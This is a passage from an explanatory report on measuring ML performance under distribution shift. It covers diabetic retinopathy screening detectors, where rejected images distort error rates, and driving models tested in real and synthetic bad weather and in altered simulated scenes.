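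A hospital needs to repeat its local test if it later buys new scanners, changes its procedures or treats different patients. The falling score at Shenouda's institution is a reason to repeat the test on recent images even when nothing obvious has changed. Each test also needs separate results by department and scanner, because a model that has learned to recognise which ward an image came from can score well across the whole hospital.

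Testing at other hospitals can still expose shortcuts that work only locally. But a test at any hospital will miss a shortcut that works everywhere unless it includes patients for whom the shortcut fails. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, score well at every hospital, and then miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

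## Diabetic eye screening: from test images to working clinics

Researchers have followed Google's detector for diabetic retinopathy from a first test on stored photographs to several years of use in clinics. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Screening programmes photograph the back of each eye and refer patients with signs of the disease to a specialist. The detector's accuracy held up well in clinics. Much of the trouble came from photographs it rejected because their quality was too poor to grade, which an ordinary error rate does not count.

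### The first test

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained neural networks to detect *referable* disease, which means moderate or worse retinopathy, signs of swelling in the central retina, or both. For training, they used 128,175 retinal photographs from American screening sites (EyePACS) and three Indian eye hospitals. They tested the networks on 9,963 new EyePACS photographs and on 1,748 from three French hospitals that had supplied no training data.

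Two rates describe such a detector. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of cases without the disease that it clears. The detector gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Gulshan and colleagues reported two thresholds:

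| Threshold | Test set | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for high sensitivity | American | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Chosen for high sensitivity | French | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Chosen for high specificity | American | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Chosen for high specificity | French | 87.0% | 98.5% |

The change of country made little difference. But these figures cover only photographs that most of the human graders considered fully gradable, which excluded 1,158 of the American photographs (nearly 12 percent) and only three of the French ones. The French set therefore tested a change of patients and hospitals, but hardly any change in image quality.

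Gulshan and colleagues also reanalyzed the American set, counting an ungradable photograph as a reason for referral. At the high-sensitivity threshold, sensitivity was 96.7 percent, but specificity fell from 93.4 to 84.0 percent, so false alarms rose from 6.6 to 16 percent of the photographs that needed no referral. The paper's abstract gives only the figures for gradable photographs.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a retrospective study from Thailand's national screening programme, also reports accuracy on gradable images. The detector found 96.8 percent of moderate or worse cases, against 73.4 percent for the programme's own graders, with slightly lower specificity (95.6 against 98.0 percent). The grader, the detector or both called 15 percent of the 29,943 photographs ungradable. Adjudicators reviewed a sample of those on which the grader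 and detector disagreed and sided with the detector 71 percent of the time, so many of its rejections were reasonable given the poor quality of the photographs.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google brought the detector to clinics there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks to produce a result. The detector could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes.

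Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics. They found a mismatch between the image quality the detector needed and what the clinics could supply. MIT Technology Review reports that the detector rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had designed it to reject poor images to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*, which describes the same clinics, reports 30 to 200 patients per screening day.

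Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis. One nurse told the researchers that some patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph to get it accepted. They were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the patient's trip was unnecessary.

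The researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every such patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. The new procedure helped patients without changing the detector's error rate.

### Coverage and the error rate

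*Coverage* is the share of inputs on which a system gives an answer. A detector that rejects 21 of every 100 photographs has a coverage of 79 percent. If c is the coverage, the error rate for all patients is

E = c × e(answered) + (1 − c) × e(rejected)

Here e(answered) is the error rate on the photographs that the system grades, and e(rejected) is the share of patients whose photographs it rejects who end up with a wrong result or none. The second rate depends on what the clinic does for them next. A study that leaves out rejected images reports only e(answered).

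That figure can improve without any benefit to patients. For example, a hypothetical system grades 1,000 patients and makes 100 errors. Its developer then raises the quality threshold, and the system rejects 200 patients, who accounted for 36 of the errors. It now makes 64 errors on 800 patients. The reported error rate falls from 10 to 8 percent, a relative reduction of 20 percent, though the network that grades the photographs has not changed.

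Suppose 20 of the 200 rejected patients have the disease. The system used to flag 12 of them, along with 28 healthy patients. If three quarters of the flagged patients went to a specialist, specialists saw 30 patients and diagnosed 9. After the change, the clinic refers all 200 because their photographs are bad. If 40 percent of them go, specialists see 80 patients and diagnose 8. The reported error rate has fallen by a fifth, but specialists see 50 more patients and diagnose one fewer.

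With better follow-up, the same rejections could help patients. If 60 percent of the rejected patients saw a specialist, the specialists would find 12 cases instead of 9. A clinic can also widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and take another photograph during the same visit.

Human graders reject photographs too, so a detector's rejection rate is best judged against theirs. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021) describes a test of another detector, IDx-DR, in Dutch diabetes care. Three human graders accepted the images of 80.4 percent of 1,410 patients, and IDx-DR accepted those of 66.3 percent, about 200 fewer people. How staff used the system may explain part of the gap, since the review mentions problems with the system's prompt to retake images.

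### Accuracy in the field

Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study of the detector's accuracy on patients as they came in. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients from nine primary care sites. The detector's sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4 percent for the detector and 95.5 percent for the specialists.

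This is good evidence that the detector's accuracy carried over to Thai clinics. It is weaker evidence about care. The sites referred 31.5 percent of patients, a figure that combines referrals for signs of disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), a review in Retinal Physician, puts the share of images rejected at 8 to 39 percent. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee call the expected benefits, such as more patients acting on a referral, "implied but unproven". They add that patients may be unable to get specialist treatment even if screening finds more disease.

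The longest record comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where the detector has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked one photograph from each of 4,537 randomly sampled patients at 45 sites, taken between 2019 and 2023. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, sensitivity was 97.0 percent and specificity 96.4 percent. The detector graded four patients with advanced disease as moderate, but that grade still qualified them for referral, so it missed no advanced cases in the sample.

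Brant and colleagues, whose team included Google staff, counted only photographs on which all three human graders reached consensus. This probably removed some of the hardest images, so accuracy across all patients may be somewhat lower. But the results are close to those of earlier studies, and the sample includes three makes of camera and many rural patients.

Coverage had not improved as much. The detector rejected 947 photographs (20.9 percent), more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy, while the graders found 13.1 percent ungradable. It rejected 32.5 percent of photographs from people over 60, against 14.9 percent from younger people. Brant and colleagues suspect the cause was cataracts and pupils that did not widen fully. The clinics referred patients with rejected images, which protected them from a missed diagnosis but also sent many people without the disease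 to specialists.

### When a system should have rejected an image

High coverage is not always good either, because a system can clear a patient from an unreadable photograph. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), the largest independent comparison, includes data on this. The study tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. No company had trained its system on images from this service.

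All eight systems did at least as well as the first-line human graders on the more serious stages, and each found between 95.8 and 99.5 percent of proliferative cases. The makers of 17 other systems, including Google's, did not take part, and companies with weaker products may have been more likely to stay away.

Rudnicka and colleagues counted a rejected image as a positive result, since a person would then have to look at it. They calculated sensitivity with and without the visits that human graders had found ungradable. The last column of the table follows from their figures, which imply about 5,600 ungradable visits.

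| System | Sensitivity without ungradable visits | Sensitivity with them | False alarms | Ungradable visits passed on to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.8% | 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 84% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 13.5% | 36% |

MONA had the fewest false alarms, but it cleared nearly two thirds of the visits that human graders could not grade. Some of those patients were no doubt healthy, but the graders could not confirm it from the photographs. Excluding the ungradable visits lowers MONA's miss rate from 24.8 to 15.8 percent, a relative reduction of 36 percent that comes entirely from changing which visits are counted.

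Other systems have done worse on new patients. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most of the algorithms were no better than human graders.

### Fewer errors, the same missed cases

Even with full coverage, a lower error rate does not necessarily mean that a screening programme finds more disease. If a new version of a detector raises specificity from 90 to 92 percent but leaves sensitivity at 90 percent, screening 10,000 patients would produce fewer false positives but detect the same number of cases.

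| | Test set, 50% diseased | Screening, 5% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, old and new version | 500 | 50 |
| False alarms, old version | 500 | 950 |
| False alarms, new version | 400 | 760 |
| Total errors, old version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total errors, new version | 900 | 810 |
| Relative reduction | 10% | 19% |

The new version does not reduce missed cases in either population. The error reduction looks nearly twice as large in screening because only healthy patients benefit, and they are more common there.

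Suppose instead that the new version raises sensitivity from 90 to 92 percent and leaves specificity at 90. At 5 percent prevalence, it finds ten more patients with the disease, but total errors fall only from 1,000 to 990, or 1 percent. A team comparing the two versions by total error would choose the other one, which finds no additional disease.

The first test of Google's detector provides a more extreme example. On the 8,788 gradable American photographs, the high-sensitivity threshold produces about 17 missed cases and 535 false alarms, while the high-specificity threshold produces 66 missed cases and 150 false alarms. Switching from the first threshold to the second cuts total errors by 61 percent but nearly quadruples the missed cases, with no change to the networks or photographs.

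Fewer false alarms are still useful, especially in a country with only 200 retina specialists. In a small primary care trial that HealthExec reported, a system with 92 percent specificity flagged 17 patients, 15 of whom did not have significant disease. In the Indian sample, 3.7 percent of gradable photographs showed advanced disease, and about half of the detector's positive results for advanced disease were correct.

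### Evidence after approval

Regulators have approved AI screening systems mainly on accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR in 2018 after a trial with 900 primary care patients, where the system had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark explicitly required proof that an AI system improves patients' outcomes. Most of the evidence still comes from accuracy studies, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026).

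Trials can measure outcomes. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those given an ordinary referral. That benefit came from easier access, which error rates do not measure.

For monitoring after approval, Brant and colleagues cite the FDA's guiding principles on good machine learning practice, which are general and set no limit on misses or rejected images. They believe their 2025 paper was the first large report on how any approved AI device for eye disease performed after deployment. It appeared seven years after the FDA cleared the first such device. They recommend that all manufacturers publish data on how their devices perform after deployment.

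A review for the UK National Screening Committee considered what a whole screening programme would need beyond device approval. Retinal Physician reports that the review found most commercial systems lacked comparisons of accuracy in diverse populations and prospective studies of their introduction into clinics.

A numerical standard would also have to specify how to count ungradable images. England's screening programme expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85 percent for referable disease. Six of the eight systems in the London comparison exceed that figure when ungradable visits are excluded, but only three do when they are included.

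Regular checks on a random sample are also limited because advanced disease is rare. Google's partners drew about 400 images each quarter from all uses of the detector. At the rate seen in India, such a sample contains about 13 patients with advanced disease. If sensitivity fell from 97 to 90 percent, the sample would show about one more missed case per quarter, and it would take a long time to distinguish that from chance. Programmes could detect a decline sooner by pooling results across sites. A rise in rejected images is much easier to detect, because a clinic can count them every day, by camera and by age group, without expert labels.

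## Driving at night, in bad weather and in altered scenes

Darkness, rain and snow are the usual examples of distribution shift in driving. They lower models' scores in many tests, but in one well-documented test the error rate fell at night. The result depends on the model's task and on how the testers chose the images.

### A night-time test without a drop

BDD100K is a collection of driving scenes that tens of thousands of drivers recorded in four regions, at many times of day and in many kinds of weather. Koh and colleagues considered including it in WILDS. They trained a network to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in an image, and averaged its accuracy over the nine.

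The network was right 87.1 percent of the time on a mixture of daytime and other images, and 89.7 percent of the time on images taken outside daytime. The same network's error rate was therefore 20 percent lower on the second set, at 10.3 percent compared with 12.9 percent. A network trained on images from New York scored 87.9 percent on new images from New York and 86.9 percent on images from California. Koh and colleagues saw no substantial drop in accuracy in either test and left the dataset out of the collection.

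About half of the training images in the night-time test were not taken in daytime, so only the mix of conditions changed. The task was also relatively easy. Koh and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a car at night from its tail lights, but drawing an accurate box around it is harder. There may also be fewer cyclists and pedestrians out at night, which would make "no" the right answer more often.

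Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, 2019) used the same collection for detection, which requires a model to name each object and draw a box around it. They scored models by average precision (AP), which rises with the share of objects found and falls with false or badly placed boxes. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

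This detector had a harder task, but it had also been trained without any night-time images. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, help to separate these two causes. They trained four networks for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as road or person, using 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the area that either covers, for each class, and averages the results over 19 classes. All four networks still scored lowest at night. The best one, HRNet, reached 65.3 at night and between 74.7 and 77.7 in the other conditions. For a task that requires labelling every pixel, night remains harder even when the training data include it.

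### Choosing datasets because accuracy drops

WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially, so an average gain on the benchmark will usually be larger than the average gain across all the shifts a system might encounter.

Suppose the ID error is 10 percent on each of twenty datasets. The shift raises the error to 20 percent on ten of them and has no effect on the other ten. A new method halves that increase. On a benchmark made up of the first ten, the error falls from 20 to 15 percent, a relative reduction of 25 percent. Over all twenty, the average falls from 15 to 12.5 percent, a reduction of 17 percent. If the method also adds one point of error on the ten unaffected datasets, the reduction over all twenty is 13 percent, and anyone who tests only on the benchmark will not see the added error.

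Chance adds to the effect, because measured gaps vary between random seeds and a dataset is more likely to pass the selection if its gap happened to come out large. When another team retrains the same networks, the average gap will tend to shrink even if their method does nothing. The team can guard against this by rerunning the baseline instead of copying its figure from the earlier paper.

Koh and colleagues also published results for the datasets they left out of their benchmark. On one of these, a sentiment model trained on product reviews written up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on later reviews than a model trained on reviews from those later years. For driving, they recommend detection and segmentation as better tests of distribution shift. This advice also favors tests on which performance drops, but it suits driving because a car needs to know where a pedestrian is, not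 just that the image contains one.

### How synthetic weather tests work

Collecting and labelling images in bad weather is slow, so many researchers use software to add the weather to existing images. The standard set of such *corruptions* comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C test applies 15 corruptions to ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. The software creates fog by laying a random cloud-like texture over the picture, and snow by smearing random specks into streaks and adding them to a whitened copy of the image. It creates blur by averaging each pixel with its neighbours, over a disc to imitate an out-of-focus lens or along a line to imitate a moving camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions because the test is meant to measure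 how a model copes with distortions it has not seen.

ImageNet-C's fog ignores how far away things are. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such simplified fog with the physically based simulations common in driving research. In these, an object at distance d keeps a share t of its own light, and the haze supplies the rest:

t = e^(−βd)

The attenuation coefficient β sets the density of the fog. Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to a widely used set of street scenes, uses values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At the highest value, 67 percent of the light from a pedestrian 20 metres away reaches the camera, but only 14 percent from one 100 metres away. Adding the same amount of haze to the whole image does not reproduce this fading with distance.

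Severity levels are also hard to compare between tests. *RESBev* (2026) simulates darkness by multiplying image intensity by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, so its second and third levels are almost the same, and an average over all three counts very dark images twice. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) uses rainfall densities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20 in an image-editing library, which do not correspond to millimetres of rain per hour. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests crowd-counting models, requires certain appearance statistics of its synthetic rain and snow to lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather images. This makes the images more realistic in those respects, but the researchers did not check whether models rank in the same order on real weather.

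Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average over corruptions of different difficulty, so they divide each model's error by that of a reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet. For corruption c, the *corruption error* is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + … + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the more modern ResNet-50 scores 76.7. An mCE of 76.7 does not mean that the model misclassifies 76.7 percent of the images.

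Dividing by AlexNet's error changes how much each corruption counts. If AlexNet misclassifies 50 percent of brightened images and 80 percent of foggy ones, cutting a model's error by 8 percentage points lowers its CE by 16 points for brightness and 10 for fog. The same reduction in error therefore lowers mCE more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. These weights do not reflect how often a car encounters fog or glare.

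A lower mCE may also reflect better accuracy on ordinary images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose the reference model's error is 40 percent on clean images and 80 percent in fog, and a new model's is 20 and 64 percent. The new model's CE is 64/80, or 80 percent, so it makes 20 percent fewer errors in fog. Its relative CE is (64 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 110 percent, because fog adds 44 points to its error and only 40 to the reference model's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE improved from AlexNet to ResNet but the relative measure did not. Effective robustness also separates these two sources of improvement, by comparing a model with the trend among ordinary models.

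### Data recorded in real bad weather

Sakaridis and colleagues built ACDC by driving through Switzerland with a camera for several days, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then drove the same routes in clear daylight, so each of the 4,006 labelled images is paired with an image of the same scene in good conditions. The labellers used the clear image and the original video to identify objects they could not make out from the bad-weather image alone. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total, which is partly why synthetic weather is appealing.

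ACDC's images are real, but they are not a fair sample of Swiss weather, because the team kept only stretches where the condition was intense, to make the shift as large as possible. Michaelis and colleagues note that BDD100K's "rainy" images, by contrast, often show nothing more than a wet road, and their detector scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 in rain. Two tests labelled "rain" can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether rain matters. ACDC also doesn't combine conditions, so it has no rain at night, for example. *BTSeg* (2023) describes a smaller test set, ACG, that includes such combinations. Its 922 images come from four other collections.

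Networks trained only on Cityscapes, which shows streets in clear weather, do much worse on ACDC. HRNet trained this way scores 80.4 on Cityscapes, 35.3 on ACDC and 20.6 on ACDC's night images. Training on ACDC's own images raised its ACDC score to 75.0. Sakaridis and colleagues kept the training and test locations apart, so the network had not memorised the test streets. Training on both datasets gave 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so the gain in bad weather did not lower the score in good weather.

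Some of the benefit extended to conditions missing from the training data. The network DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes and 40.7 after training on ACDC's fog images. However, the fog images came from the same camera and country as the night images, unlike those in Cityscapes, so familiarity with that camera or with Swiss roads may explain part of the improvement.

Methods that adapt a network without labels from the new conditions did much less well. Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight of them on ACDC. All eight had made large gains in a popular test where networks learn from computer-game images and then label real streets, but only two beat the unadapted network's score of 38.0 on ACDC. The best, FDA, reached 45.7, slightly less than the 47.1 that the same type of network achieved with 100 labelled ACDC images.

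### Does a gain on synthetic weather predict a gain in real weather?

Michaelis and colleagues tested one method on both kinds of image. They copied each training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which changes the textures but keeps the shapes, and trained detectors on the originals and copies together. They wanted the detectors to rely less on texture, which weather and blur easily destroy. Bad conditions lowered the detectors' scores, and the last column of the table shows how much of that loss the method recovered.

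| Test images | AP, standard training | AP, with painted copies | Change | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, average of 15 synthetic corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | +41% | 21% |
| Cityscapes, densest synthetic fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | +40% | 42% |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | +3% | 14% |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | +5% | 12% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | +1% | almost no loss |

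Performance improved on real images in every case, but only by 1 to 5 percent, compared with 41 percent on synthetic corruptions. Much of this difference arises because BDD100K's real conditions reduced performance less, so there was less to recover. As a share of the performance lost, the gains in real snow and at night are a little over half of the gain on the synthetic corruptions. The real gains are also between 0.4 and 1.0 points of AP, small enough that repeating the experiment with other random seeds could change them noticeably.

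Training on synthetic fog did not help in real fog. In the ACDC tests, a network called RefineNet scored 46.4 in fog after training on clear Cityscapes images, while SFSU, a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes, scored 45.6. A related method, CMAda, trained on real foggy images as well as synthetic ones and reached 51.2. DMAda, which was adapted to night driving, did almost as well in fog, at 50.7. CMAda and DMAda plausibly gained from training on real images with poor contrast, whether fog or darkness caused it.

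The largest comparison of synthetic and real weather for segmentation comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They scored about 26 Cityscapes-trained networks on synthetic corruptions of medium severity and on ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
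|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average score over synthetic corruptions is a reliable proxy for performance under real ones, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. The results for individual conditions support this only for snow. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did. With 26 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fog correlation runs from about zero to 0.65, and many of the networks are closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

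Even a high correlation would not show that a robustness method's gain on synthetic conditions carries over to real ones. A stronger network tends to do better on both tests, which produces a correlation even if robustness to synthetic snow has no effect on robustness to real snow. This may be why the result looks more favourable than that of the earlier ImageNet study, where robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones once the researchers controlled for ordinary accuracy. The synthetic average can help a developer choose between two unrelated networks, but it can't be used to judge whether adding synthetic snow to the training data improved performance in real snow, because that step may raise the synthetic score alone.

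Synthetic weather can also change how models rank. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compares eleven models that plan a car's path from camera images. Motion blur reversed the order of 5 of the 55 possible pairs, while synthetic snow reversed 17. In snow, OneVL rose from seventh place to second and AutoVLA fell from sixth to last. The benchmark's developers take this as evidence that the corruptions measure something that clean images do not. That is true, but the same reordering would occur if some models were unusually sensitive to the way the software draws snowflakes. Only a ranking on real snow could show whether that is the cause.

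### Letting the model drive: Fail2Drive

All the tests described so far score a model's output on recorded images. In a closed-loop test the model steers a simulated car, so a mistake changes what it sees next and can end in a collision. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is such a test, built in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of routes, about 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The pairing avoids a common problem in measuring shift, which is that the new images may be harder for other reasons.

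The researchers ran seven learned driving models three times each. The share of routes the models completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8 percent in relative terms. The table shows the four strongest models, along with a rule-based program that has full access to the simulator's data. The program's results confirm that the altered routes are solvable.

| Model | What it receives | Success, ordinary | Success, altered | Rise in failures |
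|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 48% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 117% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 81% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 180% |
| Rule-based program | All simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 57% |

The same results look much worse when measured by failure rate, as the last column shows. PlanT 2.0's success rate fell by 32 percent in relative terms, but its failure rate nearly tripled, from 15 to 42 percent. It was the best learned model on ordinary routes but second to TransFuser++ on altered ones.

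The simulator gives PlanT 2.0 the position of every object, so its failures can't come from a poor camera image. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked road. TransFuser++ has a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, yet it failed in the same kind of scene when they removed the warning sign. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive on at full speed.

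Perception failed in other scenes. A wall printed with a picture of a road cut the scores of all four models from around 100 to 0, even though TransFuser++ has lidar that could measure the distance to the wall. TransFuser++ output no bounding box for some obstacles that were clearly visible in the lidar data. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misjudged the angle of badly parked cars, and scores in these scenes dropped noticeably, although TransFuser++ sometimes avoided the cars anyway.

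The kind of alteration made a large difference. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined success with a score that deducts points for traffic violations. For the four strongest models, this measure fell by an average of 54 percent when the car had to do something new, such as wait at a blocked road, by 34 percent when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by only 7 percent when it had to brake for something with a new appearance. Braking for pedestrians often carried over to deer and zebras, which have long legs, but less often to pigs and crocodiles. The main weakness was in deciding what to do, which cannot be seen from the overall average drop of 22.8 percent.

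The researchers designed the altered scenes to expose weaknesses, so the drop does not estimate how often a car would fail on real roads. There are only about six pairs for each of the 17 types of scene, so the results for single types are rough. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that success in CARLA is not sufficient for robustness in the real world, but argue that it is necessary. This seems too strong for a model trained on real roads, which might fail in CARLA because of the simulator's graphics.

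### Hazards inserted into 66 real scenes

Instead of using a simulator, researchers can edit photographs of real roads. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues did this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026) to test models that explain their reasoning in words before they plan a path. They drew 66 scenes at random from recordings in Germany and had an image-generating model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, insert a hazard into each, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist. The hazard had to be a plausible continuation of the previous two seconds and serious enough to require a different plan.

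No human driver ever faced these hazards, so there is no correct path for comparison. Gemini therefore also acted as the judge. It decided whether the model's reasoning responded to the hazard, whether its planned path did, and whether the two fitted together. Foutter and colleagues had trained their own planner to keep its reasoning consistent with its actions. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

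| Planner | Path responds | Reasoning responds | Both respond and agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 21 of 66 | 12 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Same starting model, trained only to follow human paths | 16 of 66 | 11 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Same starting model, rewarded by a general AI judge | 14 of 66 | 6 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, a publicly available model | 10 of 65 | 11 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

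The paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo on the strictest measure, which is a difference of two scenes. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 3 to 17 percent for the new planner and about 2 to 13 percent for the others. Testing the planners on the same scenes reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but not enough to show that the new planner is better. In the most favourable case, it handled the same three scenes as Alpamayo and two more. If the two planners were equally good, the new one would still get both extra scenes a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take close to a thousand scenes per planner.

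The evidence about planned paths is better. The new planner responded in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in 10, a difference of more than twice its standard error. But the two models differ in many ways besides the new training. The new planner responded in only five more scenes than a version that started from the same model and learned only to follow human paths, a difference of about one standard error.

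These intervals do not include the uncertainty from using Gemini as the judge. In a separate check on ordinary driving scenes, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of judgements. If it wrongly accepted 5 percent of the failed responses here, each planner would gain about three false successes, as many as the rivals' total. The comparison may also favour the new planner, which learned from a critic trained on Gemini's judgements. Foutter and colleagues call the results a directional signal because none of the planners had seen AI-generated images in training, and a planner may therefore fail because of the editing as much as the hazard.

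Small edited sets are still useful for finding faults. In one scene with an inserted cyclist, the planner trained to follow human paths generated text saying that it should slow down, then produced a plan to speed up. One example shows that this mismatch can happen, and a team can look for the cause without knowing how common it is.

### Why fewer detection errors may leave the driving unchanged

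Average precision and mIoU count a miss the same way whether or not it affects what the car does, which can depend on how far away the missed object is. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a person in its lane and its camera takes ten images a second, one for every 1.4 metres. With a half-second delay and firm braking, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. An old detector misses the person in the first 20 images and a new one in the first 16, which is 20 percent fewer misses.

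| Person comes into view at | Old detector finds the person at | New detector finds the person at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 40 m | 46 m | Both cars stop in time |
| 48 m | 20 m | 26 m | Old car hits the person at about 21 km/h, new car stops |
| 40 m | 12 m | 18 m | Both cars hit the person, the new one more slowly |

How long the misses last also matters. If the new detector's four extra detections were scattered among the misses, a system that brakes only after several detections in a row would react no earlier. Conversely, a detector could make the car safer with no improvement in its error rate if its misses were spread out so that no gap lasted long.

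Many errors involve things outside the car's path. An mIoU score gives sky, fences and people equal weight, so a network can raise its score by outlining fences better. On ACDC's fog images, a network trained on fog scored 98.2 for sky and 53.5 for people. The same network scored 78.2 for people when trained and tested on snow images. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog is the hardest condition for recognizing people and bicycles because distant ones are small and lose contrast. Developers who want to assess collision risk should therefore report misses separately for people and vehicles in or near the planned path, by distance.

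Small differences in the driving plan can matter more than large differences in perception. In one scene in *GWMDriveVLA*, six plans from the same model differed by at most 46 centimetres. Two scored about 87 out of 100, and the other four scored zero because they left the drivable area. A better detector that shifts the plan by a few centimetres may therefore affect the outcome in only a few scenes, but decide it in those.

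*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured both path errors and collisions for a method that adjusts a driving model while it is in use. The researchers tested the method on six models with synthetic weather. In the densest fog, it removed 57.6 percent of the path error added by the fog, but only 23.3 percent of the added collisions. For changes in brightness, it removed 24.7 percent of the added path error and 32.2 percent of the added collisions.

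## Detecting unfamiliar objects on the road

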